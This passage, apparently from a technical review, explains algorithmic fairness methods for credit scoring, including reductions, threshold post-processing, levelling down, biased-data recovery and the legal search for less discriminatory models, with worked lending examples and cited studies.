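| Adult, sex | 18.1 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 21.8 |
| Adult, race | 9.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| COMPAS, sex | 28.4 | 34.8 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 | 13.7 | 23.6 | 11.3 |
| Credit cards, sex | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Credit cards, age | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

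Accuracy changed by less than one point in every case. On the Adult data, predictions became more equal overall but less equal among people who actually had high incomes. On COMPAS, both gaps between men and women grew. This may be because each model keeps changing in response to the other, so training doesn't always reach a good compromise.

### Reductions

A developer can also state the largest acceptable gap and look for the most accurate model that respects it. Standard fitting software can't handle such a constraint directly. In 2018 Alekh Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík and three co-authors showed how to reduce the problem to a series of ordinary ones, in which some mistakes simply cost more than others. The method, often called exponentiated gradient after the rule that updates the penalty, works with the quantity

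error + λ × (gap − tolerance).

For demographic parity, the steps are:

1. Fit a model in the usual way and measure the gap in approval rates.
2. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, raise λ. In practice, this puts a charge on every approval in the favoured group and an equal bonus on every approval in the other.
3. Refit the model with the charge and the bonus included in the cost of each decision.
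4. Repeat, lowering λ whenever the gap closes or reverses.
5. Keep all the models, and pick one at random for each applicant.

The worked example needs only two models. A loan to someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying earns 0.2 units on average, so a charge below 0.2 changes nothing, and the approval rates stay at 90% and 70%. Once the charge exceeds 0.2, the lender refuses group A's middle applicants, and the group's approval rate drops to 60%. Neither model satisfies demographic parity, but the lender can approve 70% of each group by using the first model for a random third of applicants and the second for the rest. This reduces its earnings from 860 units to 820.

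This assumes that the lender can consider group membership when it decides. If it can use the group only in training, and the score is the only input, it must treat everyone with the same score alike. It can then help group B only by approving more people with low scores, because more of them belong to group B. The most profitable rule that equalises approval rates exactly is to approve all 2,000 applicants, which reduces earnings to 700. With more inputs, the lender would lose less, but only to the extent that those inputs reveal the group.

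Developers can also use reductions for equalized odds by penalizing gaps in error rates instead. The method compares well with encoders. In Matsui Smola and Smola's experiments, it came close to the best possible balance when the tolerance was tight. Microsoft (2020) reports that Fairlearn, its free toolkit for reductions and threshold adjustment, cut a disparity between men and women in a set of loan applications from 8 points to 1, with no statistically significant cost to the lender.

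The drawback is the lottery, which in the example gives loans to only one in three of group A's middle applicants, although all of them are equally likely to repay. The method also produces a set of decisions more than a score, which matters to a lender that uses scores to set interest rates. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) applied reductions to XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost's average AUC over twelve prediction tasks fell from 0.803 to about 0.70.

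### Tests on credit data

*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) compares six methods on five public credit data sets, with sex as the protected attribute. In the March 2026 revision, several methods achieve perfect equality between men and women.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
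| Credit approval (690 cases) | Fair representation | 55.9% | 50% | 0 |
| German Credit (1,000) | Fair representation | 69.7% | 50% | 0 |
| Central Asian lender (8,755) | Fair representation | 91.3% | 50% | 0 |
| PAKDD (38,896) | AdaFair | 73.5% | 50% | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters refused. A value of 50% with no gaps means that the model made the same decision for everyone. The fair representation for the Central Asian lender still gives the correct result for 91.3% of customers, because about that share had good credit.

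Giang and colleagues rate AdaFair highly overall. It trains a series of small models, each time giving more weight to the records that the earlier models got wrong, with an adjustment for the group that has more errors. On the Taiwanese data it had the highest accuracy, 81.6%, and an approval gap of only 0.6 points. But the only ordinary models in the comparison were four simple ones with default settings, so part of AdaFair's advantage may come from combining many models rather than from its treatment of fairness. Reductions did well on the credit approval data, but their balanced accuracy on the Taiwanese data was 50.3%, hardly better than chance. A much larger comparison favours adjusting the thresholds of a finished model instead.

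### Why German Credit and Adult prove little

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from two old data sets. German Credit, which appeared in a public repository in 1994, is so small that chance can easily decide which method looks fairest. Giang and colleagues held back 300 of its 1,000 loans for testing, of which only about 93 would have gone to women. If 70% of applicants were approved, the gap in approval rates between men and women would have to exceed about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. In their results, a simple model with no correction had a gap of 0.2 points, while reductions produced one of 9.5 points in favour of women. Both gaps are below that threshold and come from a single random split of the data, so neither is strong evidence of how the same method would treat the next 300 applicants.

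Adult is much larger, with 48,842 people, but it contains no loans. Its models use census data released in 1996 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Nobody receives anything for a favourable prediction, and a wrong one causes no defaults, so the data can't show what a method would cost a lender. *Retiring Adult*, a 2021 paper, introduced newer American survey data as a replacement. That data covers income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, but it doesn't cover repayment either.

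Even a large credit data set can be a poor test if it has little disparity to correct. In the Taiwanese data, Li and colleagues' models start with a gap of only 2.1 points between men and women. A method that halves this gap removes only about one point, and the result doesn't show whether the method would work on a gap of 20 points.

### Language models as an alternative

General-purpose language models can also make predictions from a table if someone turns each row into a sentence. Developers try to make these predictions fairer by choosing which past cases to include in the prompt, for example equal numbers from each group. Li and colleagues tested eight such methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and compared them with eight conventional methods, using the six tasks in the adversarial training table. On average, the conventional methods were 11.1% more accurate, and their gaps between groups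 were 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the measure.

With sex as the protected attribute, the language-model methods averaged 66.9% accuracy on the credit-card data, compared with 81.0% for the conventional methods. A lender that approved everyone would have been right about 78% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5, didn't change the overall result, but Li and colleagues tried them only on the Adult data.

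Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because their test sets contained equal numbers of people from each combination of group and outcome. Balancing the test set this way removes the difference in base rates, which removes some of the gap in approvals. In the worked example, the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 18 without any change in the lender's decisions. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced test sets to realistic ones, the average gap in approval rates more than doubled.

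The conventional methods also had more data, since they used the whole training set while each prompt contained 16 examples. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model's weights, let it learn from the whole set too. This helped considerably, but the fine-tuned models were never significantly fairer than the conventional methods, and they predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

### Fairness built into foundation models for tables

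Tabular foundation models are a more natural fit for loan records. Their developers train them on a huge number of tables, so that a user can supply past cases with known outcomes and get predictions for new ones without further training. Fairness is harder to add to these models because the user never runs a training process that could include a fairness constraint.

Kenfack and colleagues built adversarial training into the original training of a model they call FairTFM. They generated 300,000 artificial tables and treated a random column in each as the protected attribute. One part of the model predicted the outcome and another predicted the protected attribute, while the part they shared learned to make the protected attribute harder to predict. A lender would only have to mark the protected attribute in its past records, and the model doesn't need a new applicant's group.

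The researchers tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the survey data that replaced the Adult dataset, with sex, age or race as the protected attribute. A higher λ puts more emphasis on fairness.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Approval gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 0.801 | 12.1 points | 9.8 points |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.760 | 11.6 points | 9.7 points |
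| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 10.7 points | 9.4 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |

At the lower setting, FairTFM matches the accuracy of logistic regression with clearly smaller gaps. It is about 4 points less accurate than TabPFN 2.5, but little of that loss may be due to fairness training, because FairTFM is also a much simpler model. On ten of the tasks, Kenfack and colleagues found it about as accurate as a model of the same design and size with no fairness training. The higher setting reduced accuracy.

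The model also seems to remove information about the group specifically. In tests on income data from Alabama, a separate model could predict the protected attribute from the raw inputs with an AUC of 0.78, but its AUC was only 0.54, close to guessing, when it used FairTFM's internal representation at the higher setting. With age as the protected attribute, conventional models trained with reductions achieved a better balance between accuracy and equal error rates than FairTFM, though they needed retraining for each task.

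## Setting decision thresholds after training

A lender can also leave a finished model unchanged and adjust only how it turns scores into decisions. This is called post-processing, and it works even on a model the lender bought and can't retrain. Hardt and colleagues set out the standard version and call the result a derived predictor. It bases each decision on the applicant's score and group and, where necessary, a random draw. To set it up, the lender needs past outcomes by score and group, but not the inputs used to compute the score.

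### Points that both groups can reach

Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate (FPR) and one true positive rate (TPR). In the worked example, the lender can choose from four thresholds for each group.

| Approve | A: FPR | A: TPR | B: FPR | B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scores of 0.9 | 24% | 72% | 7.5% | 45% |
| Scores of 0.6 and above | 72% | 96% | 47.5% | 85% |
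| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting these rates with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis gives the points of each group's ROC curve. The lender can reach any point on a straight line between two of a group's points by choosing randomly between their thresholds for each applicant. If it applies a threshold of 0.6 to a random half of group A and 0.9 to the other half, the group's FPR is 48% and its TPR is 84%, midway between the two rows of the table. The lender can also reach the points below these lines by making its decisions more random.

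Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height on the ROC graph. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so both groups must be at the same point, on or below both ROC curves. At any given false positive rate, the group with the lower curve therefore limits the true positive rate for both.

The lender then looks for the most profitable way to meet the requirement. Under equal opportunity, it has to close the 11-point gap between group A's TPR of 96% and group B's TPR of 85%. To lower group A's TPR by one point, it must refuse 12.5 people who score 0.6 and would each earn it 0.2 units on average, which costs 2.5 units. To raise group B's TPR by one point, it must approve 20 people who score 0.3 and would each lose it 0.4 units on average, which costs 8 units. The cheapest solution is to lower group A's TPR to 85%, which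 costs 27.5 units.

Under equalized odds, the most profitable shared point is one where the two groups' lines cross, with an FPR of 53.3% and a TPR of 86.7%. The lender reaches it by approving 61% of group A's middle applicants, all of group B's middle applicants, and 11% of the people in group B who score 0.3. The table gives the best solution under each criterion, with average numbers of approvals where the lender uses a lottery.

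| Criterion | A: approved | B: approved | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 700 | 860 |
| Equal opportunity | 762.5 | 700 | 832.5 |
| Equalized odds | 783.3 | 733.3 | 823.3 |
| Demographic parity | 700 | 700 | 820 |
| Predictive parity | 900 | 450 | 810 |

Most of these lotteries are needed only because the example has just three scores. With a continuous score, one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity or demographic parity, while equalized odds generally still requires some randomness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a proof by Baumann and colleagues that, under predictive parity, the best rule may set an upper limit on one group's scores instead of a lower one, and so refuse that group's safest applicants.

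The method works less well if the lender has only a list of approvals and refusals. The lender then can't tell group A's middle applicants from its safest ones, so to reach equal opportunity it has to randomly refuse 11.5% of the group A applicants it would have approved. Its earnings fall to 798 units instead of 832.5.

### Levelling down

Under both equal opportunity and demographic parity, the lender approves the same 700 people in group B as before and closes the gap only by refusing more people in group A. Under equal opportunity, 82.5 of the people it newly refuses would have repaid, and under demographic parity, 120 would have.

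Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is common in algorithmic fairness and rarely justified. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients for follow-up, until further false alarms would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this would leave more cancers undetected and help no Black patient.

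Levelling down happens because a criterion such as equal opportunity requires two rates to match but doesn't set how high they should be. Developers choose the most accurate or most profitable solution, which changes the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy or profit. These are usually borderline cases in both groups, so one group tends to gain while the other loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) also reports zero-sum trade-offs between groups in a study of eight methods on 44 prediction tasks.

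Whether group B gains depends on how likely the applicants just below the threshold are to repay. In the worked example, these applicants have only a 0.3 chance of repaying, so approving them is expensive. If their chance were 0.45, the cheapest way to reach equal opportunity would be to approve about 243 of them without refusing any more applicants from group A. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so they would not distinguish between these outcomes. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a reader needs each group's rate to see who gained and who lost.

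Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group. Suppose the lender had to approve at least 90% of the applicants in each group who would repay. Group A already meets this standard. In group B, the lender would have to approve another 100 people who score 0.3. This would reduce its earnings to 820 units, the same as under demographic parity, but it would make 100 more loans instead of 200 fewer.

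However, the case for such a minimum is weaker in lending than in medicine. An unnecessary scan does a patient limited harm, but 70 of those 100 new borrowers would default. The objection to levelling down also depends on the lender having enough money for everyone it wants to approve. If the lender could make only a fixed number of loans, each loan it withheld from group A could go to someone in group B.

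Equal opportunity can still help group B indirectly, by giving the lender more reason to improve its predictions about the group. Suppose an extra check could divide the 300 people in group B who score 0.3 into 60 with a 0.9 chance of repaying and 240 with a 0.15 chance. An unconstrained lender would earn 48 more units with the check, by approving the 60. Under equal opportunity, the lender would earn 70.5 more units, because the check would also nearly close the gap in true positive rates. Group B benefits only if the lender can get this information and acts on it.

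### Credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues used the 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under each criterion. They compared four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. The table shows the share of the maximum profit this lender would keep, and the equivalent shares for the worked example at two break-even rates.

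| Rule | 2003 scores, break-even 82% | Worked example, break-even 50% | Worked example, break-even 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 96.8% | 75% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 95.7% | 51% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 95.3% | 67% |

The lender would earn the most by setting a separate threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of the group's members with that score repay. Using a single threshold for all groups reduces profit only slightly, but Black people who would repay are then much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay. Under demographic parity, they are more likely to qualify. Equal opportunity reduces profit by less than a quarter as much as demographic parity does.

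Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender can't use the score's greater accuracy for white applicants. The lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose repayment is hardest to predict. It also lends more cautiously, so people in all four groups who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a calculation, not from a lender that tried the rules, and they count a default on any account, not only on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose this definition because it made the differences between the criteria clearer. The costs depend heavily on the break-even rate. In the worked example, raising it from 50% to 82% makes every criterion far more expensive and equalized odds more expensive than demographic parity, so the ranking in the 2003 data does not always hold.

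### When a constraint raises accuracy

So far, every constraint has cost the lender money because its scores were correct. If the records are wrong, a constraint can undo some of the harm they cause. Suppose again that everyone got a loan for a period, but that staff wrongly recorded one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters. The lender then refuses group B's middle applicants, whose score appears to be 0.48. According to its records, it would earn 672 units, but it actually earns 780.

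Suppose the lender imposes equal opportunity using the same faulty records. The cheapest way to satisfy it is to approve all of group B's middle applicants, who appear to lose the lender only 0.04 units each, and to lower group A's true positive rate to 85%. The constraint looks expensive because recorded profit falls to 628.5 units, but true profit rises to 832.5 units. Because a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses, each extra unit of true profit is also one more correct decision, and accuracy rises from 71.5% to 74.1%.

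This works because the errors are unrelated to the score. Staff misrecorded a fifth of the repayers at every score, so the lender approves the same share of recorded repayers as of actual repayers. If the errors were concentrated at certain scores, the constraint could do harm. For instance, if staff misrecorded only the 90 repayers in group B who score 0.3, the lender would seem to favour group B, and the cheapest way to equalise the recorded rates would be to refuse 34 more people in that group.

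In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a general version of this result. In their model, the training data omit some good outcomes from the disadvantaged group (B) and record others as bad, while the other group's (A's) records are correct. They show that the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the faulty data can also be the most accurate rule on the true data. Under this constraint, a lender that refused most of group B would also have to refuse most of group A, and group A's correct records would show how many errors this causes.

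The result requires that the disadvantaged group not be too large and that outcomes not be too hard to predict. For example, if the group makes up no more than a quarter of the population, the result holds as long as the best possible rule is wrong less than a third of the time. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data and equal base rates.

In their model, equalized odds can correct the data when some of a group's repayers are missing, but not when some are misrecorded as defaulters. Approving a misrecorded repayer counts as a false positive, so the correct rule appears to have unequal error rates. Demographic parity corrects for neither problem. Reweighing the records works against either problem alone, but it can fail when some of the group's repayers are misrecorded and some of its defaulters are missing, because the two errors can cancel out in the totals and leave nothing for the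 weights to correct.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and robust. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because its most profitable rule has true positive rates of 96% and 85%. Equal opportunity therefore recovers only 52.5 of the 80 units lost to the faulty records. On the same records, demographic parity and equalized odds also recover only part of the loss, raising true profit to 820 and 817 units respectively.

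A lender can't tell from the records alone whether it is in this situation, because a constraint lowers recorded profit whether the records are right or wrong. The lender needs separate evidence of misrecording.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

After 2016, many researchers assumed they could easily improve on a method as simple as post-processing, and hundreds of papers reported doing so. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors made many of these comparisons unfair. Hardt co-invented the method they defend.

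Researchers made two errors when comparing post-processing with other fairness methods. The first was to start from different models. If fairness training on a neural network beats post-processing on a logistic regression, the reason may be that the neural network predicts better. The second was that they usually required post-processing to equalise error rates between groups exactly, while letting other methods keep some accuracy by leaving a small gap.

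Cruz and Hardt corrected for both with a step they call unprocessing. To measure how good each model's underlying scores were, they chose a new threshold for each group that maximized accuracy, ignoring fairness. They did this for every trained model, including those trained to be fair. They then took the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions, post-processed it to leave gaps of various sizes between groups, and compared the results with all the original models on data held back for testing.

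They did this for 1,000 models on each of 11 tasks, covering 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method with 50 settings each. The fairness methods included fair representation learning and reductions. In every task, the single post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of statistical error. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while reductions took at least ten times as long to train as the basic model.

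An earlier result helps to explain this success. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the best possible one, post-processing it gives nearly the best possible decisions under equalized odds or equal opportunity. If a mistake costs at most 1, the average loss exceeds the minimum by no more than

2√2 × d,

where d measures how far the score is from the ideal. To find d, take the share of people above each threshold under the two scores, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group, and find the largest difference. The most accurate models in the census tasks used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and often predicts very well from tables of data.

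Post-processing can't restore information that is missing from a score. The redlining lender's score, for example, uses only the applicant's neighbourhood. To satisfy equal opportunity with this score, the lender would approve everyone in North and a random 520 of the 600 members of group B in South. It would earn 707 units, compared with 832.5 if it started from the original score.

The 11 tasks also overlap, since ten use American census data. The five main census tasks predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and moving house, with four racial groups. Another five repeat these predictions with only two groups, and in four of them the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 percentage points. The last task uses a medical survey. None involves lending, and the study tests only equal error rates and doesn't cover adversarial training. In three of the five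 main census tasks, the model that Cruz and Hardt chose to post-process had been trained with a fairness method. The study therefore shows that the benefit of such methods there came from better scores, not that the methods are useless.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) train a neural network so that its decisions lose less accuracy when the developer tightens the fairness requirement. Thresholds still determine the final decisions, and the developer can change them without retraining. The researchers scored each method by the range of combinations of accuracy and approval gap that it could match or beat, so higher scores are better. On the COMPAS data, their method scored 0.82 and ordinary post-processing scored 0.76. A method that works entirely during training scored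 highest, at 0.84, although some of its settings gave poor results. On the Adult income data, their method scored 0.80 and ordinary post-processing scored 0.79, a smaller difference than the typical variation between runs.

These results don't overturn those of Cruz and Hardt. Sakata and Fukuchi tested demographic parity instead of equal error rates, used only neural networks, and did not unprocess the competing models. Two of their four data sets consist of photographs of faces, from which a network can learn a wider range of representations than it can from a table of loan records.

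Other recent work gives some support to post-processing. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on models trained with artificial records, which developers generate to protect the privacy of the people in the real data. On average, post-processing balanced accuracy and fairness better than changing the data or the training did. Combining approaches may not help much, since *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports that correcting a model during training and then post-processing it generally gave results between those of the two methods used alone.

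Post-processing can also fail because of how developers apply it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's threshold tool on data from lending, criminal justice, education and other fields. The tool reduced the gap between groups in favourable prediction rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 5 points.

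Most of the failures at large gaps were caused by very small groups. The gap is measured between the most and least favoured groups, and the COMPAS test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. It had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new students, and the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points. A lender should therefore set its thresholds on loans that it didn't use to train the model.

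One of the lending tests produced severe levelling down. Narla used loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and compared borrowers by income. Before post-processing, a lender that refused everyone the model expected to default would have refused the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. After post-processing, the two refusal rates were almost equal, but the rate in every quarter had risen from under 4% to about 40%, although only 20% of the borrowers defaulted. The constraint was not the only cause, because the tool also switched from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives more weight to catching defaults. The study didn't measure the effect of that change separately.

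### Why lenders rarely use group thresholds

Group-specific thresholds are legally risky because they make the applicant's group a reason for the decision. Under equal opportunity, the lender in the worked example approves every member of group B who scores 0.6 but only 54% of group A members with the same score. If the groups are races or sexes, a refused applicant from group A could point to someone with the same score whom the lender approved. This comes very close to disparate treatment, and the lender's own software would contain the evidence. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) concludes that such thresholds often violate disparate treatment rules and that organisations in regulated fields often can't use them, even where they offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy.

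In practice, most American lenders outside the mortgage market would also have to guess an applicant's race from name and address. If the lender in the example assigned a random fifth of each group to the wrong threshold, the gap in true positive rates would shrink only from 11 points to about 6.

If the lender can't use group membership when deciding, post-processing loses most of its advantage. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) notes that post-processing methods that are optimal with the protected attribute are no longer optimal without it. In the worked example, the most profitable rule that exactly satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds would then be the same as for demographic parity, which is to approve all 2,000 applicants. This rule earns 700 units.

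## Less discriminatory models of equal accuracy, and what the law requires

A lender that cannot use separate thresholds for each group may still be able to switch to a model that predicts about as well and produces a smaller gap in approval rates. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. It applies one rule to everyone and doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, so it avoids the main legal objection to group thresholds.

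### Three steps of a disparate impact claim

A disparate impact claim begins with evidence of a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women. The lender must then show that the practice causing it serves a legitimate business need, for instance that its model predicts default reasonably well. If the lender succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

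This last step matters most for statistical models, because a lender can usually show that its model predicts repayment. Yet there is little case law on it, because courts rarely reach this step in lending cases and regulators usually settle before anyone argues about it (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*).

In a lawsuit, the person suing usually has to find a less discriminatory alternative, and would need the lender's data to build it. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lenders should have a duty to search for one themselves. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) adds that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if the lender could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort.

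### Many models of equal accuracy

The case for a duty to search for less discriminatory models depends on model multiplicity, the existence of many models with nearly equal accuracy that produce different decisions for individuals or groups. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as which past loans go into the training sample and which random numbers the software starts with. Each choice changes the scores slightly, which can change the decision for applicants near the threshold.

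Suppose the lender in the worked example no longer knows each applicant's exact risk. It has two models, and each wrongly scores 100 of the middle applicants below 0.5. Model 1 makes 20 of these mistakes in group A and 80 in group B, and Model 2 makes 80 in group A and 20 in group B.

| Model | A: approved | B: approved | Gap | Adverse impact ratio | Accuracy | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
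| Exact scores | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.78 | 75.5% | 860 |
| Model 1 | 88% | 62% | 26 points | 0.70 | 74.5% | 840 |
| Model 2 | 82% | 68% | 14 points | 0.83 | 74.5% | 840 |

A lender that uses Model 1 could switch to Model 2 and cut the gap by almost half at no cost. But if its scores were exact, it could not narrow the gap for free, because it would lose money whenever it refused someone at 0.6 or approved someone at 0.3. Multiplicity therefore helps only to the extent that a model makes avoidable mistakes, which another model can distribute differently.

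Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model can be if it approves groups at equal rates. In the worked example, a lender that could foresee every outcome would have to make 150 mistakes in 2,000 decisions to equalise approval rates, such as refusing 150 people in group A who would repay. It would still be right 92.5% of the time. Real models are usually far less accurate, so a lender can't argue that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy is mathematically impossible. But the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay. With the scores it has, the lender in the example can't equalise approval rates without losing money. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not mean a suitable model is always available or easy to find.

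In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) retrained three common types of model thousands of times on the Adult data, American employment data and New York mortgage applications. The gap in the rate of favourable predictions between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points across the retrained models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points.

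These ranges probably overstate what a large lender could achieve. They compare the extremes of thousands of models built from samples of only 3,000 records, and models built from larger samples would probably differ less. None of the models predicted repayment. The mortgage models predicted whether a lender had issued the loan, so their accuracy measured how well they reproduced past lending decisions.

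### Ways to search

Lenders traditionally remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check whether the gap shrinks without much loss of accuracy. This method is easy to explain to a regulator, but with 20 inputs it tests only 20 of more than a million possible combinations. In a model with thousands of inputs, removing one often changes little because others carry much the same information.

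In a broader search, the lender trains many candidate models with different samples, settings or inputs, discards any whose accuracy falls outside a chosen tolerance, and picks the remaining model with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues tested a simple version that chose the smallest gap among 100 candidates without screening them for accuracy, then measured the chosen model's performance on new records. On the Adult data, its gap was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and up to 1 point for random forests. The chosen random forests also predicted slightly better than average, but the chosen logistic regressions predicted worse. On German Credit, the search produced no significant improvement.

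The candidates can also be different types of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing types early in development, which takes little computation and can supplement or replace trying many settings of one type. They also report that, in earlier work, a method called distribution matching reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without making the models less accurate.

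Gillis and colleagues developed an exact method for linear models, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of inputs is high enough. It finds the weights that

minimise the gap between groups in FNR,

subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ and FPR ≤ FPR₀.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayers the model refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's overall rates. Gillis and colleagues limit both error rates because an equally accurate model could cost the lender more by refusing fewer repayers but approving more defaulters.

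The software records whether a given set of weights leads to the right decision for each past applicant. It then searches systematically, discarding whole ranges of weights that cannot beat the best model found so far. It continually reports the smallest gap it has found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve. When the two figures are equal, the lender has proof, which random retraining can't provide, that no linear model has a smaller gap on those records.

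Gillis and colleagues ran 18 such searches on three data sets, with a time limit of one hour. Each search found a model with a smaller gap, and 14 proved that no linear model could do better. In one search, on about 2,100 credit records from FICO, the gap in false negative rates between people with thin files and everyone else fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points, and both overall error rates fell slightly.

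The improvements carried over to new records in 15 of the 18 cases, but some of the results look too good to rely on. In five of the six searches on German Credit, the new model correctly approved every repayer in the sample. The sample had about 200 people and the model had 56 inputs, so the model had probably memorised some of the records.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, which means it can take even a fast computer an impractical amount of time. But they also prove that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the best answer. They conclude that computational difficulty is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

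### When to stop searching

Critics of a duty to search object that nobody has said how much effort is enough. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule for lenders that keep retraining a model. The lender first decides how much one more candidate costs, c, and how much a one-point reduction in the gap is worth, b. It stops when it expects the next candidate to reduce the gap by less than c / b points. The expected reduction is

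chance that the next candidate beats the best so far × average improvement if it does.

The lender doesn't know either figure, but it can calculate an upper limit for each. The improvement can't be larger than the smallest gap so far, because a gap can't fall below zero. After t candidates, the lender can be 95% confident that the chance of beating the best one is no more than

1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

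Suppose another candidate costs $1,000 and the lender values each point of reduction in the gap at $1,000. The lender should then stop when it expects another candidate to reduce the gap by less than one point. If the smallest gap after 104 candidates is 14 points, the formula gives at most a 7.1% chance that another candidate will have a smaller one. The expected reduction is therefore at most 7.1% of 14 points, which is just under one point, so the lender can stop.

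The limit is deliberately cautious because it has to hold whenever the lender stops, even after bad luck. Before the search begins, the chance that the 105th candidate will be the best so far is only 1 in 105. But if the first 104 candidates were unusually poor, the lender has a much better chance of improving on them.

In their experiments, Hays and colleagues could calculate the true expected reduction from each new model. After about 60 models, it had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. A lender following the rule would generally have trained tens of models more than necessary, but the added cost would have been small. The researchers estimate that training all of their roughly four million models would cost about $165 in rented computing time. Large lenders have far more data, so each model would cost them more.

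The rule applies only to repeated runs of a fixed training procedure. It can show that more retraining is not worthwhile, but the lender might still find a better model by changing the inputs, the type of model or the data.

### Chance findings and missing outcomes

Some apparent improvements are due to chance. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true gap of 20 points, and the lender tests each on a different random sample of 500 applicants from each group. The standard error of each measured gap is about 2.4 points, so the smallest measured gap will be about 14 points on average. If the lender tested that model on new applicants, the gap would probably be close to 20 points.

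A lender can guard against this by setting aside some records for a final test. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such records, because the people proposing an alternative have already seen the data. They imagine a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's original data and everyone who applied later. It is perfectly accurate on the original data and has no gap between groups on the later data, but is useless for new applicants. A very flexible model can fit the data in a similar but less obvious way. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge an alternative by its likely future performance, taking its complexity into account, instead of relying only on its measured results.

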